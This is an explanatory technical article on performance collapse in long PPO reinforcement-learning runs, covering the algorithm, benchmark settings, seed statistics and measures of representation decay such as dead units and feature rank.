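# Performance collapse of PPO in long training runs on Atari and MuJoCo

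## How PPO trains an agent and how the benchmarks are run

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it trains a program by trial and error using rewards. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler substitute for the earlier trust region policy optimisation. Engineers now use PPO to control robots, play real-time strategy games and fit language models to human feedback (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*).

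A PPO agent with the usual tuned settings can improve for millions of steps and then lose most of what it learned, although nothing in its environment has changed. A large and lasting fall in score like this is called a *performance collapse*. In a *plateau*, which is milder, the score stops rising before it reaches what is attainable, but it does not fall. Researchers have studied collapse mainly on two families of tasks, Atari video games and simulated robots.

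### Policies, returns and advantages

At each step, an agent observes a state s (such as a screen image or a set of joint angles), chooses an action a and receives a numerical reward. Its *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode (one game or one attempt at walking). Implementations usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With the common value γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size.

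The *value* V(s) of a state is the average return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking that action, minus the value of the state. For example, if a state has a value of 10 and the expected return after moving left is 12, moving left has an advantage of +2, so the agent should do it more often. An action with an expected return of 7 has an advantage of −3, so the agent should take it less often.

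PPO trains two neural networks, or two output layers on one shared network. The *actor* is the policy, which takes in the state and outputs action probabilities. The *critic* predicts the return from the same state, and PPO uses its predictions to judge the actor's choices.

Nobody knows the true advantages, so PPO estimates them from the critic's errors. For each step t, with reward Rₜ, it computes

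δₜ = Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

If the critic predicts 10 both before and after a step that earns a reward of 1, then δ = 1 + 9.9 − 10 = 0.9, and the step went better than predicted. A single δ leans heavily on the critic, which may be wrong, so PPO adds the later ones with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The sum in generalised advantage estimation ends where the recorded data end. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, the weight falls to 54% after ten steps and below 5% after fifty.

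### One iteration

PPO alternates between collecting data and learning from it. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) call this cycle the outer loop and the learning phase within it the inner loop.

1. The current policy plays in N copies of the environment for T steps each. The N × T recorded steps are the *rollout*. Episodes need not finish within it, because the critic's prediction for the last state stands in for everything that would have followed.
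2. PPO computes an advantage estimate for every step of the rollout, and from it a target for the critic (the estimate plus the critic's old prediction).
3. The program shuffles the rollout, cuts it into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. A full pass over the rollout is an *epoch*, and PPO makes several. The steps come from Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's change by running averages of its past gradients and squared gradients.
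4. The updated policy becomes the new "old" policy. The program throws the rollout away and starts again.

The gradient steps maximize the actor's clipped objective minus the critic's squared prediction error, plus (on Atari) a small bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the policy, which keeps the agent exploring. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists further details of the standard code that the 2017 paper leaves out. Two that recur in work on collapse are rescaling the advantages in each minibatch to mean zero and standard deviation one, and shrinking any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5.

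### The clipped objective

Older policy-gradient methods take one gradient step per sample and then need fresh data, because a changed policy would have behaved differently. PPO gets more out of each rollout by correcting for the difference. For every recorded action it computes the *probability ratio*

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

where the old policy is the one that collected the data. The average of r × Â over the rollout then estimates how much better the new policy would do. The estimate is good only for policies close to the old one, a range known as the *trust region*. Schulman and colleagues' earlier method enforced the region with an explicit constraint on the difference between the two policies, which needed costly second-order optimisation. PPO puts a cheaper rule in its place:

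L = average of min( r × Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â ).

The function clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) returns r itself inside the interval and the nearer end of the interval outside it.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and the old policy chose an action with probability 0.25 and advantage +2. Before the first gradient step, the probability ratio r is 1 and the clipped and unclipped terms both equal 2. When the probability has risen to 0.28, r is 1.12 and both terms equal 2.24. The objective rises by 2 for each unit of r, so the gradient pushes the probability up. Once the probability passes 0.30, r exceeds 1.2 and the clipped term stays at 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. At 0.35, for example, r is 1.4 and the unclipped term is 2.8, but the objective takes the minimum, 2.4. Its slope is now 0, so this sample no longer contributes to the actor's clipped gradient.

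For an action with a negative advantage, the objective is flat when r is below 1 − ε, because the action's probability has already fallen far enough. Taking the minimum also allows the gradient to correct an update that moved the probability in the wrong direction. For example, if ε = 0.2, the advantage is +2 and r has fallen to 0.7, the unclipped term is 1.4 and the clipped term is 1.6. The minimum is the unclipped term, so its gradient pushes the probability back up.

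Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after each rollout, because every ratio is then exactly 1. It also doesn't strictly bound the ratio on later steps. Even where the objective is flat for one sample, steps on other samples change the same weights and can move that sample's ratio well past 1.2. This becomes important once the network's internal representation deteriorates.

Clipping improved scores in the original tests. Schulman and colleagues compared variants of the objective on seven simulated-robot tasks, with three random seeds per task and one million steps per run. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, because it scored far below a random policy on one task.

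### Why the data keep changing

*Non-stationarity* is change in the data or the targets on which a network trains. A network that learns to classify a fixed set of photographs has none, but a reinforcement-learning agent always has some, even in a game whose rules never change, because its own policy affects what it sees. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, distinguish two sources. As the agent improves, it visits different states, so the inputs to both networks change. The returns also change, and with them the critic's targets.

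In the Atari game Breakout, for example, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A beginner loses the ball quickly and sees almost nothing but full walls, so when the agent becomes competent, the walls with holes are new to its networks. The competent agent also scores more points starting from a full wall, so the critic's formerly correct prediction for it is now too low. The actor's target changes too, because an advantage compares an action with the policy's current average, and a return that was good for the beginner may be poor for the competent agent.

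Some experiments also change the environment on purpose. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses a task called Slippery Ant, in which the friction between a simulated robot and the floor changes to a new random value every two million steps. A fall in score on this task is partly a failure to readapt. Performance collapse in the sense used above happens while the environment stays the same, so results from Slippery Ant are only indirect evidence about it.

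Moalla and colleagues vary the number of epochs. More epochs mean more gradient steps on each rollout before the next one replaces it, so the networks fit more closely to data that will soon be out of date. Changing the number of epochs doesn't change the game or its best possible policy.

### Atari and MuJoCo

The Arcade Learning Environment runs Atari 2600 games. The agent sees pixels and picks from a short list of joystick actions, so the actor outputs one probability per action. The standard code converts each 210 × 160 image to an 84 × 84 grey one and stacks the last four so that the network can infer how things move. It also skips frames, repeating each chosen action for four frames and adding up the rewards. One agent step is therefore four frames, so a run length is ambiguous unless it specifies steps or frames.

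The code replaces each reward with its sign (+1, 0 or −1), so the agent cannot distinguish a large reward from a small one. Otherwise, no single learning rate would suit every game, because scores differ enormously. In the 2017 tests, PPO ended at 20.7 on Pong and 2.3 million on Atlantis. The network has three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by a layer of 512 units. All four layers use the ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero.

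MuJoCo is a physics engine that simulates jointed bodies. The tasks include Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Humanoid and Ant, and in most the aim is to move forward. The agent receives readings from the body instead of images and sends a continuous torque to each joint. Dohare and colleagues describe an ant with eight joints. The reward depends on the distance covered, with a penalty for large torques, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the ant jumps too high. The networks are small, with two layers of 64 units and the tanh activation, which maps values to between −1 and 1.

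For continuous actions, the actor outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution for each joint instead of a list of probabilities, and the agent samples that joint's torque from the distribution. The standard deviation, sigma, is the *action noise*. In OpenAI's code, sigma starts at 1, is the same in every state, and is trained like any other weight. The code treats the joints as independent, so the probability ratio of a whole action is the product of the ratios of its components. A ratio of 1.03 for each of eight joints gives 1.03⁸ ≈ 1.27, which exceeds a clipping limit of 1.2.

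### The settings, in 2017 and since

"Standard settings" means the tuned values from the 2017 paper as used in common code libraries, which don't match the paper exactly. Most libraries copy OpenAI's published code, which changed several times after the paper. The ICLR Blog Track post shows how much these changes affected scores on Breakout: 275 in the paper, 114 with an October 2018 version of the code, and 409 with the last version, from January 2020. The settings file on Hugging Face for Stable-Baselines3, a popular library, also differs in one detail.

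These are the Atari settings. *Annealing* means lowering a setting linearly to zero over the planned length of the run.

| Atari | Schulman and colleagues | OpenAI's code | Stable-Baselines3 | Moalla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout (environments × agent steps) | 8 × 128 | 8 × 128 | 8 × 128 | 8 × 128 |
| Minibatch size | 256 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Epochs | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4, 6 or 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.00025, annealed | 0.00025, annealed | 0.00025, annealed | 0.00025, constant |
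| Clipping range ε | 0.1, annealed | 0.1, constant | 0.1, annealed | 0.1, constant |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

OpenAI's code sets the number of environments to the number of processors in the computer. The eight in its column comes from the paper, and the ICLR Blog Track post uses the same number.

| MuJoCo | Schulman and colleagues | OpenAI's code | Moalla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
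| Rollout (steps) | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Minibatch size | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Epochs | 10 | 10 | 10, 15 or 20 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003, annealed | 0.0003, constant |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Entropy bonus | none | none | none |

Moalla and colleagues say that PPO collapsed on Atari at four epochs under the tuned settings of the 2017 paper, but their settings differed from that paper's in two ways. The 2017 paper used three epochs on Atari, and the four come from OpenAI's code. More importantly, the 2017 paper annealed both the learning rate and the clipping range on Atari, while the collapse experiments held both constant. On MuJoCo, the constant learning rate matches the 2017 paper, which mentions no annealing there, but differs from OpenAI's code.

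An annealed run has a fixed end, where the learning rate reaches zero and further training changes nothing. To study longer training, researchers must either stretch the schedule or drop annealing. On Atari, however, the claim that PPO collapses with its standard settings is true only for those settings combined with a constant learning rate, which might be part of the cause.

Smaller differences in setup matter for particular mechanisms. OpenAI's Atari code gives the actor and critic one shared network with two output layers, while Moalla and colleagues train two separate networks, except where they test sharing. They skip three frames instead of four because the newer Atari interface lacks a step that merges neighbouring frames to remove flicker. Their emulator also repeats the previous action at random a quarter of the time. On MuJoCo, they squash the torques with a tanh function and make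 sigma depend on the state, because a sigma independent of the state would not respond to changes in the network's representation. The MuJoCo experiments in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stay closer to common practice by using the default settings of CleanRL, a library modelled on OpenAI's code.

### How many gradient steps a run contains

Atari runs last hundreds of millions of steps and MuJoCo runs a few million, but their lengths are much closer when measured in gradient steps. On Atari, PPO splits a rollout of 8 × 128 = 1,024 agent steps into 4 minibatches of 256, and 4 epochs give 16 gradient steps. On MuJoCo, it splits a rollout of 2,048 steps into 32 minibatches of 64, and 10 epochs give 320 gradient steps, ten times as many per agent step.

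| Run | Rollouts | Gradient steps per rollout | Gradient steps in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2017 paper: 40 million frames, 3 epochs | 9,766 | 12 | 117,000 |
| Atari, 100 million frames, 4 epochs | 32,552 | 16 | 521,000 |
| Atari, 100 million frames, 8 epochs | 32,552 | 32 | 1.04 million |
| Atari, 200 million frames, 4 epochs | 65,104 | 16 | 1.04 million |
| MuJoCo, 2017 paper: 1 million steps, 10 epochs | 488 | 320 | 156,000 |
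| MuJoCo, 5 million steps, 10 epochs | 2,441 | 320 | 781,000 |

The Atari rows after the first use the frame skip of 3 from the collapse experiments, so 200 million frames are 66.7 million agent steps. Training for five million MuJoCo steps takes as many gradient updates as training for 150 million Atari frames. If collapse depends more on the number of updates than on the amount of experience, that would help explain why it occurs after fewer environment steps on MuJoCo. Extra epochs also add updates, so eight epochs over 100 million frames take exactly as many as four epochs over 200 million.

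The 200-million-frame row assumes that "steps" means frames. Moalla and colleagues label that run, on the game Phoenix, "200M steps" without saying whether they mean frames or agent steps. Elsewhere they equate 1% of a 100-million-frame Atari run with about one million training steps, which fits only if steps are frames. If they were agent steps, the run would contain 3.1 million gradient steps, three times as many.

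The original benchmarks were short. The 2017 Atari runs stopped after about a ninth of the gradient steps in the 200-million-frame run, by which point their learning rate had decayed to zero. The MuJoCo runs stopped at one million steps. According to the ICLR Blog Track post, libraries that later published their own scores mostly used similar run lengths, typically 10 million agent steps on Atari and one to five million on MuJoCo, with a single outlier at 44 million. When Dohare and colleagues trained PPO on the ant task for 50 million steps with constant friction, its score rose for about the first 3 million steps and then fell, so a one-million-step benchmark would have shown only the improvement.

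## Collapse in long runs: the experiments and their seeds

Two groups supplied most of the evidence that PPO's performance collapses in long training runs. Moalla and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks, with five random seeds for every combination of settings. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant robot for 50 million steps and repeated the run 30 times.

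A *seed* is the number that initializes a program's random-number generator. In a PPO run, it fixes the networks' starting weights, the random events in the environment, the actions the agent samples and how each rollout is shuffled. Runs that differ only in their seeds therefore show how much of a result is due to chance. Any reinforcement learning experiment occasionally produces a bad run, so a single collapse proves little. Dohare and colleagues warn that results in this field vary more than in supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled examples. Negative findings need more runs, and even then they are less definitive.

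### The Atari runs

Five of the six games (BattleZone, Double Dunk, NameThisGame, Phoenix and QBert) come from Atari-5, a set that Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter recommended in 2023 as a substitute for the whole Atari collection that needs less compute. Moalla and colleagues added Gravitar, in which rewards are rare and the agent has to explore to find any. They trained each agent for 100 million frames, about 33 million decisions, at a constant learning rate. For every game they tried 4, 6 and 8 epochs with five seeds each, for a total of 90 runs.

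Each recorded score is the average return of the most recently finished training episodes. Only eight copies of the game run at once, so a score may average just one or two episodes. Because a single low score is weak evidence, a drop counts as a collapse only if it lasts.

Scores collapsed in three of the six games. Moalla and colleagues examine Phoenix and NameThisGame most closely. A collapsed agent gives its actions nearly equal probabilities whatever is on the screen, so it plays almost at random. Moalla and colleagues call the collapse unrecoverable because further training did not restore the score.

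Collapse came earlier with more epochs. Moalla and colleagues also varied the clipping range ε, but the time to collapse did not rise or fall steadily with ε, so they rejected it as a way to study the problem. They say that extra epochs let them observe the collapse sooner, and that it would happen without them.

Extra epochs make the agent fit each rollout more closely, which is the effect Moalla and colleagues wanted to vary. But because they kept the learning rate the same for every epoch count, extra epochs also meant more weight updates of the same nominal size. Runs with eight epochs and half the learning rate would help to separate the two effects.

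### Four epochs on Atari

The runs with four epochs are the most relevant to ordinary use, because four is the usual number. On Phoenix, these agents seem not to have collapsed in the first 100 million frames. In a caption for this game, Moalla and colleagues contrast a policy that does not collapse with policies that do. The plot has one curve for each of the three epoch counts, so the policy that does not collapse is most likely the one with the fewest epochs, four.

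In an appendix, they extended the four-epoch Phoenix experiment to 200 million steps (probably frames), and the score collapsed too. They also trained three seeds on NameThisGame with four epochs and report a collapse "when trained for long enough", but the caption doesn't give the length. They conclude that collapse happens at every epoch count if training continues.

At four epochs, the evidence for that conclusion comes from two games, and PPO had collapsed on both in the main experiments. The conclusion is also hard to refute, because a run that doesn't collapse within 200 million frames might still collapse at 400 million. On Phoenix, with four epochs and a constant learning rate, the collapse came between 100 and 200 million frames. That claim is narrower but more useful to someone planning a run.

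The timing of collapse on Phoenix is consistent with PPO collapsing after a fixed number of gradient steps. If it does, an agent trained with four epochs should last twice as many frames as one with eight, and an agent with six should last a third longer than one with eight. Phoenix agents collapsed within 100 million frames at the higher epoch counts and within 200 million at four. Many other rules would produce the same order, though, so testing this one would require the exact collapse times of individual runs.

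These runs all used a constant learning rate, so they don't test the original annealing schedule stretched over 200 million frames.

### The MuJoCo runs

For continuous control, Moalla and colleagues used the tasks Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid. They trained for five million steps with 10, 15 or 20 epochs, using either the usual tanh activation or ReLU. They ran each combination with five seeds, for a total of 120 runs.

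Performance reportedly collapsed in three of the four tasks. The exception is most likely Humanoid with tanh, because its feature rank (a measure of how varied the network's internal representation is) never fell to the low values that accompanied collapse elsewhere. The feature rank for Ant with ReLU also stayed above those values.

The figure of three in four covers all the epoch counts together, so it does not show whether the standard ten epochs are enough to cause collapse. Among the runs that Moalla and colleagues plotted individually, their public run log lists three under "Hopper 10" and one under "HalfCheetah 10". If the 10 stands for epochs, they illustrated collapse on MuJoCo with runs that used the standard number, and ten epochs were enough to cause it on at least one of the two tasks within five million steps. Because these four runs were picked for illustration, they cannot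 show how often collapse happens at ten epochs.

The MuJoCo agents that Moalla and colleagues trained also differed from common practice in their output layer, which used squashed torques and state-dependent noise. Anticipating the objection that this layer causes the collapse, they show in an appendix that agents with an ordinary Gaussian collapse as well.

Moalla and colleagues also rescaled observations differently from OpenAI's code, which updates the mean and standard deviation of each sensor reading throughout training. They computed these numbers once, from the first 4,000 steps of random behaviour, and then froze them so that the rescaling would not add another source of change. But a trained robot may move much faster than a random one, so its readings can lie many standard deviations from the mean, and the network then receives inputs far larger than those it started with. Their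 list of MuJoCo settings also omits reward rescaling, which the standard code applies. Nobody has shown that either difference contributes to the collapse, but both make these results weaker evidence about PPO as a library user would run it.

### Thirty ants on a floor that never changes

The constant-friction ant experiment has the most seeds. Its average score over 30 runs peaked at about 3 million steps. Dohare and colleagues report that after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode and could not learn to walk efficiently again.

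The failure lasted a long time. An episode on this task has at most 1,000 steps, so each agent had at least 30,000 more attempts in the remaining 30 million steps. An agent that had merely learned a poor way of walking had many chances to find a better one.

Moalla and colleagues stopped their runs at five million steps, only about two million after the peak that Dohare and colleagues found. Performance on a task that seems safe at five million steps may therefore be early in a long decline. The two groups' Ant results are not exactly comparable because their implementations differ.

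Dohare had already reported the problem in a 2023 workshop paper with Lan and Mahmood, "Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning". Moalla and colleagues cite it, along with other papers by Dohare from 2021 and 2023, as earlier evidence that PPO agents lose their ability to learn over long training. They say these papers described the fall in score and traced it to the Adam optimiser, but did not connect it to the state of the network's representation.

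### Could the collapses be accidents?

Suppose that a new seed has a probability p of collapsing in a given game with given settings. If the seeds are independent, the probability that all of n runs collapse is pⁿ. With p = 0.37, three runs out of three would collapse about 5% of the time, because 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. If all three runs do collapse, any rate below 37% would make that outcome rarer than one in twenty. Statisticians then call 37% the one-sided 95% lower bound. The general formula is

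p_min = 0.05^(1/n).

The same reasoning works in reverse when no run collapses, and it then gives the highest rate that the result allows.

| Number of runs | Lowest plausible rate if all collapse | Highest plausible rate if none collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 15 | 82% | 18% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |

If all three seeds collapse, collapse is probably not rare. If only one seed in twenty collapsed, all three would collapse in one experiment in 8,000. But three seeds are too few to show that most seeds collapse, because all three would still collapse in one experiment in eight if only half of seeds did.

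The lower bound also drops quickly with each run that survives. It is 34% for four collapses out of five and 19% for three. Exact counts therefore matter a great deal in small experiments, but Moalla and colleagues do not state in words how many of the five seeds collapsed at each setting. They plot the mean of the five with a shaded band from the worst run to the best. If the top of the band falls to the level of random play, all five collapsed. If only the bottom falls, at least one did, but the band does not show how many.

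The table below shows the formula's results for the runs without extra epochs. The last column assumes that every seed collapsed, so it shows the strongest evidence each experiment could provide.

| Task | Source | Length | Seeds | Lowest plausible rate if every seed collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 4 epochs | Moalla and colleagues | 200 million steps | five by their general rule | 55% |
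| NameThisGame, 4 epochs | Moalla and colleagues | not given in the caption | 3 | 37% |
| Ant, constant friction | Dohare and colleagues | 50 million steps | 30 | 90% |

The way NameThisGame was chosen weakens its bound somewhat. Moalla and colleagues ran longer experiments on games where they had already seen a collapse, which is sensible but makes a chance result more likely. In the extreme case, a researcher would train three seeds on each of six games and report only the worst game. Three collapses out of three would then have six opportunities to occur by chance, and the lower bound would fall from 37% to 20%. The actual reduction is smaller, because they chose the game from runs with other settings.

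Unlucky seeds can't reasonably explain the collapse on Ant. Even if three of the 30 runs had not collapsed, the lower bound on the collapse rate would be 76%.

### Five seeds, used again and again

Moalla and colleagues used the same five seeds for every configuration, so a Phoenix agent trained with eight epochs starts from the same weights as one trained with four epochs and the same seed.

This design is good for comparing epoch counts because the two runs in each comparison have the same start. If the number of epochs made no difference, the run with eight epochs would collapse before the run with four on all five seeds in only one of 32 experiments. Five unmatched runs on each side would give a less reliable comparison.

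The design is less good for estimating how often PPO collapses, because the 15 runs on a game start from only five different networks. If the starting weights determined whether an agent collapsed, 15 collapses would count as no more than five, and the lower bound on the collapse rate would be 55%. If the starting weights did not matter, the 15 runs would be independent and the bound would be 82%.

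A single QBert run failed at the very beginning of training. The runs with the two other epoch counts must have used the same starting network, yet they did not fail in this way. This suggests that the starting weights alone do not explain this kind of failure, and that something after the start, such as the order of the minibatches or the number of epochs, made the difference.

Moalla and colleagues argue that the benefit of more seeds would not justify the extra computation. Their experiments, including the tests of remedies, took about 11,300 GPU hours for Atari and about 25,500 CPU hours for MuJoCo. Their argument is reasonable for the study as a whole but weaker for its central claim. One Atari run of 100 million frames takes about ten hours on an Nvidia A100, so five more Phoenix runs with four epochs and 200 million frames each would take about 100 hours, less than 1% of the Atari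 total. If all ten seeds collapsed, the lower bound on the probability of collapse would rise from 55% to 74%.

### What an average can conceal

The ant curve is an average of 30 runs, and its shaded band is a 95% bootstrapped confidence interval. To compute such an interval, a program repeatedly draws 30 runs at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and measures how much the average varies between draws. The band therefore shows the uncertainty in the average, not the spread of individual runs.

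A gradual fall in the average score can come from sudden collapses in individual runs. If each of the 30 Ant runs scored 4,000 until it suddenly dropped to zero, and the drops were spread evenly between 3 and 20 million steps, the average would fall in a nearly straight line over those 17 million steps. It would look the same if all 30 runs had slowly declined together. The difference matters for finding the cause, because a sudden collapse suggests a damaging update or a threshold, while a slow decline suggests damage that builds up steadily.

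An average near zero could also include a few ants that did not fail. If healthy ants score 4,000 and failed ants score zero, three healthy ants among 30 give an average of 400, which is close to the bottom of a plot whose axis runs to 4,000. Dohare and colleagues write that the ant fails every episode, which suggests that no ants stayed healthy, but they do not give a count of runs.

Smoothing has a similar effect on the Atari curves. Moalla and colleagues record about 1,000 points per run and smooth them with a moving average whose coefficient is 0.05. If this means that each new point counts for 5%, an agent whose score suddenly drops to zero still shows half its old score 14 points (1.4 million frames) later. The plotted score takes nearly six million frames to fall below 5% of its old value, so a collapse that looks gradual may have been sudden.

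Their most complete picture of final scores is a set of box plots, in which each box pools all 15 runs on a game. A low tail shows that some agents finished with low scores, but not whether they used four epochs or eight, so the plots cannot separate ordinary use of PPO from the accelerated version.

### Could it be a bug?

Repeating an experiment with different seeds cannot rule out a bug in the program, because every seed would be affected by the same bug. This is a concern with PPO because its results depend on many small details of code, and Moalla and colleagues had written a new codebase on top of the TorchRL library. To check their codebase, they modified scripts from the CleanRL library and reproduced the collapse with those. They published the scripts and the records of the runs.

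The CleanRL runs make it unlikely that a bug in the new code explains the collapse. The CleanRL scripts had to be modified because they follow OpenAI's code, which anneals the learning rate. The same team made the changes, so the runs are a check on its software but not an independent replication. They also don't rule out a flaw in the experiment's design that both versions share.

Moalla and colleagues also reproduced their runs on three computer clusters with the same type of Nvidia processor, which rules out a faulty machine as the cause. The repeats give no new evidence on whether the results depended on the choice of seeds, because a run with the same seed on the same type of processor gives exactly the same result.

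The ant experiment is better evidence that a coding error did not cause the collapse. A different team, at the University of Alberta, ran it with different code for a study mainly about image classification. Both teams saw PPO learn and then fail on tasks that did not change.

### Games and tasks that did not collapse

QBert is the clearest exception on Atari. Apart from the run that failed at the start, Moalla and colleagues saw neither a collapse nor a decline in feature rank at any epoch count. The failed run does not count as a performance collapse here because its agent never learned anything it could lose. A few other runs also failed from the beginning, and Moalla and colleagues left them out of one of their statistical comparisons.

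If the 14 healthy QBert runs were independent, they would put the rate of collapse within 100 million frames at no more than 19%, with 95% confidence. They had only five different starts, so a more cautious upper limit is 45%.

Feature rank fell in five of the six games, while scores collapsed in three, so in at least two games the score held up for the full 100 million frames despite the lower rank. Those agents may have been heading for a collapse after the run ended, as the four-epoch agents on Phoenix apparently were at 100 million frames. They may also have had enough rank left to play well indefinitely. Longer runs on those games are needed to find out which.

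Gravitar needs separate treatment because its rewards are so rare that an agent may never score high enough for its performance to collapse. A stable score on Gravitar is therefore weak evidence of stable learning.

Aitchison and colleagues picked the Atari-5 set to represent the whole collection in ordinary score comparisons, so the three collapses in six games did not come from a search for failures. Six games are still very few. If they were a random sample from the standard collection of 57, the share of games that collapse under these conditions, which include the runs with six and eight epochs, could be anywhere from 12% to 88%, or roughly 7 to 50 games. The share is probably lower at four epochs and 100 million frames.

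### Newer runs, from 2025 and 2026

Three more recent papers are relevant, but none repeats the Phoenix experiment. Tong (2025), in *Manifold Percolation*, reports a collapse on the MuJoCo task HalfCheetah. The agent, trained with the standard learning rate of 0.0003 and minibatches of 64, did well early on but lost much of its score after epoch 180, although the reward function had not changed. This agrees with the earlier MuJoCo results, but it is only one task, and Tong does not give the number of seeds. Tong also does not say how many environment steps an epoch contains, so the timing cannot be compared with the collapses above.

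In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained PPO on 26 Atari games for up to 50,000 rollouts of 2,048 agent steps each. The longest possible run has about 102 million agent steps (410 million frames) and 1.6 million gradient steps, about 1.5 times as many gradient steps as a 200-million-frame run on Phoenix with four epochs. Kim needed good agents to generate training data for another kind of model, and describes the resulting agents as performing well.

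Several of Kim's settings could have prevented a collapse or kept it from being recorded, which weakens the evidence against collapse, even though Kim's experiments cover more games and more updates than the study by Moalla and colleagues. The learning rate fell linearly to zero over the run. An extra penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from the one that had collected the data. The network used the ELU activation, which, unlike ReLU, does not set all negative values to zero, so its units are less likely to become permanently inactive.

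Kim also stopped a run early, with a patience of 300, when the average of the last 100 returns no longer improved. Early stopping is a sensible way to get a good agent, but it ends the run soon after scores peak, so a researcher who uses it will rarely see a collapse. It removes the part of the run needed to test what PPO does when training continues.

In the third paper, *Local Guidance, Global Impact*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe PPO as strong in stationary (unchanging) environments and look for failures when tasks change. They trained one agent on three levels of StarPilot, a spaceship game from the Procgen collection, in order of difficulty. The agent learned the first level but collapsed when the next one began. Separate agents, each trained from scratch on one level, solved all three levels.

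Liu and colleagues used the separate agents to establish that PPO could solve each level, so difficulty alone does not explain the collapse. PPO might still collapse on a fixed level, and testing for that would require training each agent far beyond the point of success.

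## Dying units and shrinking representations

An Atari agent's score can hold up for tens of millions of frames while its policy network deteriorates. Moalla and colleagues tracked this deterioration through the pre-activation norm, dead units, feature rank and capacity loss. The norm begins to grow long before the score falls, so damage inside the network is a plausible cause of the collapse. Causation is harder to establish because some agents with similar damage keep playing well.

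### What the four measurements record

The last hidden layer of the Atari actor has 512 units. For a state s, unit i multiplies each output h(s) of the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias:

zᵢ(s) = wᵢ · h(s) + cᵢ.

The sum zᵢ is the unit's *pre-activation*. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the unit's output is φᵢ(s) = max(0, zᵢ(s)). The 512 outputs are the *features*, and the final layer computes the action probabilities from them alone.

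The *pre-activation norm* is the length of the vector of pre-activations, averaged over a batch of states:

‖z(s)‖ = √(z₁(s)² + z₂(s)² + … + z₅₁₂(s)²).

The length of a layer's feature vector, or feature norm, can stay the same while its pre-activations grow in magnitude. Suppose a ReLU layer has two units with pre-activations 3 and −4. The pre-activation norm is 5, the features are 3 and 0, and the feature norm is 3. If the second pre-activation drifts to −40, the pre-activation norm rises to about 40 but the features stay the same. Moalla and colleagues found that as units died, the feature norm could stay stable while the pre-activation norm grew sharply.

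A ReLU unit is *dead* if φᵢ(s) = 0 for every state s in the batch. A tanh unit rarely outputs exactly zero, so Moalla and colleagues count it as dead if the standard deviation of its output across the batch is below 0.001. Other researchers count *dormant* units, a looser category. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) defines a unit as dormant if its average absolute output is less than a tenth of the average for its layer. A unit that fires weakly on a few states can therefore be dormant without being dead.

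*Feature rank* measures how many independent directions the features use. If two units always give the same output, they provide one direction between them. To compute the rank, a program puts the features of N states into a table Φ with N rows and 512 columns, and finds its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the rows extend along each independent direction. The feature rank is the smallest k for which

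(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₁₂²) > 0.99.

*Capacity loss* tests whether the network can still learn something new. Moalla and colleagues took a copy of the agent at some point in training and a second network with fresh random weights. The random network played the game for at least 36,000 agent steps, and the copy then trained for one epoch to reproduce its outputs on those states. The error that remained was the capacity loss. For the critic it is the average squared difference between the two networks' predictions. For the actor it is the average over states of

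Σₐ p_random(a|s) × log( p_random(a|s) / p_copy(a|s) ),

which is zero if the copy has matched the random network's action probabilities exactly. With minibatches of 256, the copy gets only about 140 gradient steps. It starts with a fresh Adam optimiser, so a high capacity loss reflects the weights and not the running averages that Adam built up during the game.

### One list of singular values, four ranks

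Suppose the features of 1,024 states have only five non-zero singular values: 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5. Their squares are 100, 25, 4, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 130.25. The first direction accounts for 76.8% of the total, the first two for 96.0% and the first three for 99.04%, so the feature rank is 3.

Researchers use several other definitions of rank, and some give very different values for the same list. The last column shows the effect of shrinking all the features to a hundredth of their size.

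| Measure | Rule | 10, 5, 2, 1, 0.5 | All divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature rank, as used here | fewest values that hold 99% of the sum of squares | 3 | 3 |
| "srank", or "stable rank" in the ant study | fewest values that hold 99% of the plain sum | 5 | 5 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the values' shares of the plain sum | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Absolute rank | number of values above 0.01 × √N | 5 | 0 |

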